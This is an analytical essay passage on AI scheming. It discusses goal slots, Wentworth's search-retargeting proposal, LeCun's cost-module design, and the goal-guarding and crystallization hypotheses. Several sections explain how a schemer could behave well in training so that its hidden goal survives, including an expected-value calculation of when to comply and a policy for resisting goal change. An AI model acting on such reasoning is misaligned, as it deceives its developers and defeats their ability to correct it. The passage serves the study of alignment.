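The evidence for premise 1 is good, within limits. XLand's agent and the Fetch arm could take on new goals made of familiar parts with almost no extra training, but both had already been trained for a very long time. Success fell sharply on less familiar goals, such as sliding a puck farther than in any recording. XLand's general agent also still had much to gain from extra training on a single task, so a network can take on a new goal with little extra training and still perform fairly badly on it.

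The need for long practice is a weaker objection than it seems, because a developer who wants a model to write software and answer questions has to train its general abilities whatever goal it ends up with. For scheming, the relevant comparison is between two finished models that needed the same amount of training. The limit to familiar kinds of goal is a more serious objection, because a hidden goal may be of an unfamiliar kind.

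### Goal slots and tangles

Being able to change goals easily doesn't prove that the goals share competence. A table that stores separate moves for each goal can switch between them without retraining, as long as it already lists the one you want.

Premise 2 fits a system with what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The slot holds what the system is trying to bring about, and the engine consists of its world model, its reasoning and its other skills. Changing the contents of the slot makes the same engine pursue a different goal. Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. In a system with *messy* goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and the system's goals are hard to distinguish from its skills and beliefs.

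The difference is one of degree, and Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first try, just from a description. But the same person may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then reach for one without thinking.

He expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain partly messy, because habits are fast. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would work badly for trading cryptocurrency.

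In that example, though, the market changes and the trader's goal stays the same. The rules of thumb would work just as well if the trader wanted to pay for famine relief instead of a yacht, but they would get in the way if the trader wanted to steady the bond market at a loss. So habits make a goal hard to change only if they are suited to that goal, and not just to the surroundings.

Wentworth and Rohin Shah argued about this distinction in the comments on Wentworth's post. Wentworth proposes aligning an AI system by finding the process it uses to search for good plans and its internal concept of what people want, then pointing the search at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It would work only if the system has a recognizable concept of what people want and plans with a general search process that accepts different targets.

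Shah thought such a process unlikely. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs shortcuts to find a few good candidates, and changing the target wouldn't change the shortcuts. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For instance, a program looking for a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to estimate how far it has left to go. This estimate helps with any starting point and destination.

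Chess is a harder case for Wentworth's argument. Another commenter pointed out that the chess program Stockfish combines search with specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win, and imagined retargeting it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. That exact goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and never gains any, but keeping pawns on the board for as long as possible would illustrate the same point. Stockfish could still use its search and the rules of chess, but it would need a new way to judge positions, and its stored tables of won and lost endgames would be useless. The commenter expected that finding equally good shortcuts would take an entirely separate learning process.

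Stockfish, however, has only had one goal, like the robot with a single Q-table. A language model trains on a huge variety of requests, so training favors shortcuts that help with many of them over shortcuts that help with one. This is the best defense of premise 2, but it covers only the goals in training. For example, a coding assistant's habit of explaining every change is useful for nearly all requests, but would be a handicap for a system trying to hide something.

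Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether someone who could read and edit a human brain could easily retarget an adult. Wentworth said basically yes, while Shah expected the answer to be no. Wentworth listed tasks from one person's job over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He conceded that most people mostly act out of habit, and that a person whose search had one fixed target would be quite different from a normal human, so even he expects the swap to change more than the goal.

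### Designs that keep the goal separate

A designer can build a goal slot rather than rely on training to produce one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such a design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module that computes a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent acts to keep low over the long run. One part of the module, the *intrinsic cost*, is hard-wired and measures current discomfort. The other, the *critic*, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. A separate world model predicts what will happen.

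LeCun has since founded AMI Labs to build systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The company says its systems are meant to be "controllable and safe", in a statement quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

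Such an agent's goal is easy to locate in its intrinsic cost, but replacing that cost would leave other parts of the agent out of date. The critic would go on predicting the old costs until it had learned the new ones. Slides by LeCun (2022) also show how the agent can work out a good series of actions through slow planning, then train a policy module to produce them quickly and directly. That module would still produce actions suited to the old cost. According to VentureBeat, another module, the configurator, adjusts all the others, including the world model, for each task. More of the agent could come to depend on the old goal as the agent learned.

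Some of the agent's competence might depend on the cost module. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes quotes LeCun's suggestion that the intrinsic cost could include curiosity, so that the world model learns from more varied situations. Byrnes thinks curiosity is plausibly essential for the agent to work at all. If a designer swapped the whole module and left curiosity out, the agent could learn less about the world.

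Experiments with small planners show that the goal cost may itself need training. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) tested an agent that had to get from one room to another through a doorway. The simplest goal cost is the difference between the numbers an image network computes for the predicted outcome and those it computes for the goal. With this cost, the planner succeeded in 27 of 50 tests. In one failure, the agent never left its starting room. With a learned cost and the same world model and planner settings, it succeeded in 49. Learning that cost took 6,121 practice runs towards 12 training goals.

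*Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) explains how a simple cost can fail. The planner tries many candidate plans, keeps those with the lowest cost and generates similar ones. If the cost ranks the candidates wrongly, the planner can get stuck on a poor plan because every small change to it looks worse. A short extra phase of training fixed this by teaching the system to give higher costs to plans that strayed further from a successful route. So even with a separate goal and a good world model, the planner still needed a measure of progress that had to be learned through training.

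### Whether a hidden goal resembles a trained one

Language models clearly use much of the same knowledge for different prompts, but training rewards them for following prompts, not for pursuing a hidden goal. In Lampinen and colleagues' mazes, agents that were good at reaching some objects did much worse at reaching others they had only walked past.

How far this applies to a schemer depends on its goal. Carlsmith discusses Hubinger's example of a model whose goal changes from getting gold coins during the current episode to getting them over all time. This model has already practised getting coins, so only the time span is new. The longer span could still be a problem, since many goal-conditioned agents did badly on goals farther away than those in training. A coding assistant whose goal became making paperclips would be less prepared, because it was trained on text about steel and factories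 but never rewarded for running a factory.

How much competence a schemer loses also depends on when you measure it. Training gives the schemer practice at the rewarded tasks, but not at what it would do once it stopped complying. It could therefore do as well as an honest model on every test of ability and still be clumsy at taking power. The claim that scheming need not reduce competence much is much easier to defend for performance in training than for what the system could do for its own goal afterwards.

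A natural reply is Carlsmith's point that people can do a decent job of a task they have never performed. An AI system that equals them across varied work presumably can too. Lack of practice would then be less of a handicap for it than for the maze agents, which were small networks trained on little besides mazes. A language model will also have practised, for other reasons, most of the skills it needs for an unfamiliar project, such as writing code or persuading people. This reasoning makes premise 3 plausible for systems more capable than those in the experiments, but nobody has measured how competently a language model pursues a goal that training never rewarded and no prompt supplies.

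### The same work for a different reason

If a schemer and an honest model differ only in their final goal, they should do their work equally well, apart from the schemer's extra reasoning. The brick stackers were one reason to doubt this, and Carlsmith gives another. He imagines two equally intelligent, strong and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but he loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith thinks Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would be gentler pushing animals into cages, and horror and disgust would distract him. Bob's compassion is one of his values, and it also affects how well he works.

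Plenty of people do their jobs well for reasons unrelated to the work. Carlsmith mentions spies in governments they despise and people who work at hedge funds to give the money away, so the handicap isn't universal. But these people could stand the job, and Bob might not last a month. Training could similarly remove whatever made an AI system hesitate. If the hesitation came from something the system valued, though, removing it would change the system's values too.

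Scheming may also require a more calculating system than honest work does. An honest assistant can be helpful out of habit, but a schemer has to be ready to drop its good behaviour when an opportunity comes, so reasoning about power must at least partly control its habits. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, a program trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to varied situations and reliably wins, and nobody thinks it is scheming. To be a schemer, it would have to play well because it had worked out that winning would bring it power after training, which takes far more goal-directedness than playing the game does.

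A system that assists with scientific research has to plan more flexibly than AlphaStar, so it would have less to add. Carlsmith doesn't press the objection because he assumes, for the sake of discussion, that the systems in question pursue goals coherently and reason about how to achieve them. He isn't confident in this assumption, and confusion about goal-directedness is one of his top candidates for how the whole debate about AI alignment could be substantially misguided. Premise 4 is most convincing for a system with a goal slot, so it has the same main weakness as premise 2.

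### Why a cheap swap might never happen

If all four premises are true, a scheming model could be about as capable as an honest one, but that doesn't mean training would produce it. Training usually works by *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in many small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most improves the reward near the current weights.

In Hubinger's example, changing a model's goal from getting coins during the episode to getting them over all time means deleting a few words from the goal's description. But gradient descent has to make the change by adjusting the model's parameters in small steps, and Carlsmith asks whether valuing the future very slightly more would earn the model any more reward. If it wouldn't, there is no gradient towards a schemer, however similar the two goals are. The change is harder still if training also has to teach the model to reason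 about power.

He doesn't rule it out, partly because so many goals would motivate scheming. If someone has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of home, the nearest is probably Chinese, even if a typical Mexican restaurant is just as close as a typical Chinese one. Similarly, if training searches for the smallest change that would give a model the highest reward, one of the many schemer-like goals could be the closest. The comparison is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same distant neighbourhood. Schemer-like goals may be clustered this way, because a model that cares only about the current episode would have to start caring about the more distant future to adopt any of them.

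Honest goals have a different advantage in that training has been pushing the model towards them all along. A model that has learned to collect round gold things needs only a slight correction to collect gold coins. If the model's goals are entangled with its habits, those habits will also mostly suit short tasks of the kind that training rewarded. Redirecting the goals and habits together towards power in the distant future would then take much more change than correcting them slightly.

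Hubinger argues that training may still favour the schemer. A model with a nearly correct goal has to wait for episodes that expose its remaining errors, while a schemer already has a reason to do whatever earns reward. Carlsmith answers that a model that simply wants reward in the current episode would do at least as well without being a schemer. These arguments leave Carlsmith fairly worried but not confident either way.

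Scheming could also arise without a goal swap. A model might develop an ambitious long-term goal because that goal happened to correlate with reward, and start to scheme once it understood that it was in training. How easy it is to change a goal would hardly matter in that case, because the model would already have this one. Developers could try to find and penalize such goals before the model understands its situation, but they would have to think of the right tests in time.

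### Easy to install and easy to overwrite

A scheming goal must also survive the rest of training. In the usual account, the system behaves well to protect its goal, because training changes systems that perform badly. Carlsmith calls the claim that this works the *goal-guarding hypothesis*. Its extreme form, the *crystallization hypothesis*, is that a system's goals basically stop changing once it is trying to get as much reward as it can. On this view, the system is already using its abilities to get reward, so training can only improve those abilities.

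Crystallization is most plausible for a system with a separate goal slot. Carlsmith varies his example of the paid brick stacker to show what might happen without one. In this version, an altruist stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for good causes, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain. The machine makes whatever led to better stacking than expected more likely and whatever led to worse stacking less likely. If crystallization were right, the altruist could stay an altruist by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would more likely come to love the finer points of stacking and feel revulsion at a badly laid brick.

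A clean goal slot has a different problem, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose a system behaves well in training because it wants to escape later and make paperclips. A system that wanted to escape and make staples would behave just as well and get the same reward, so the reward would not stop training from turning one into the other. Something else would have to cause the change, such as a penalty that favours simpler weights or a side effect of updates that improve a skill. But if changing the goal takes only a tiny adjustment, a small cause is enough, and the reward would not reverse the change.

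A system that expected training to change its goal would have less reason to behave well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maximizer has a 10% chance of gaining power later if it complies, and that rebelling now would achieve 1% of what it could do with that power. If it expects training to leave it wanting only blue paperclips, it might value having that power later at 90% of what it would be worth with its goal unchanged, because it would still get paperclips but some resources would go to paint. Complying is then worth 10% × 90% = 9%, which is more than the 1% from rebelling, so it complies. If it expects to end up wanting staples instead, complying is worth nothing to it, and rebelling is better. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip maximizer that expected to become a staple maximizer wouldn't cooperate with training at all.

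Goal guarding can therefore work without crystallization if the goals change only a little. For example, an animal rights activist who spent decades on a factory farm, attached to the same kind of machine, might stop minding the suffering nearby but still donate the money at the end. Carlsmith suspects that the changes would be large if training leaves little slack. In the extreme case, the altruist would leave the desert caring only about bricks.

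A schemer might try to make its goal harder to change. For example, it could adopt a policy of checking whether it still wants paperclips and performing badly if it doesn't, so that changing the goal would lower its reward. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any system that isn't wildly superhuman. The system would need to know its own goals and react to tiny changes in them, and training might remove the policy.

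Developers could also correct a separable goal more easily, but only if they could find it. If a schemer behaves perfectly, ordinary training has nothing to correct. Wentworth's proposal needs much better tools for reading networks than exist today. He suggests retargeting the search regularly during training, while it is still forming, so that a misaligned system never develops. His critics' objection also applies here, because correcting the goal would make a system less capable if its shortcuts were specific to the old goal.

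LeCun's design prevents drift by making the intrinsic cost impossible to change, either through learning or from outside. This would preserve a mistaken goal as well as a good one. Byrnes describes a mistake that a designer might make. People rate video clips for how much joy and praise the humans near a robot express, and the designer trains a network to predict the ratings and freezes it inside the cost module. A robot could then get a perfect score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip so that they thanked it again and again.
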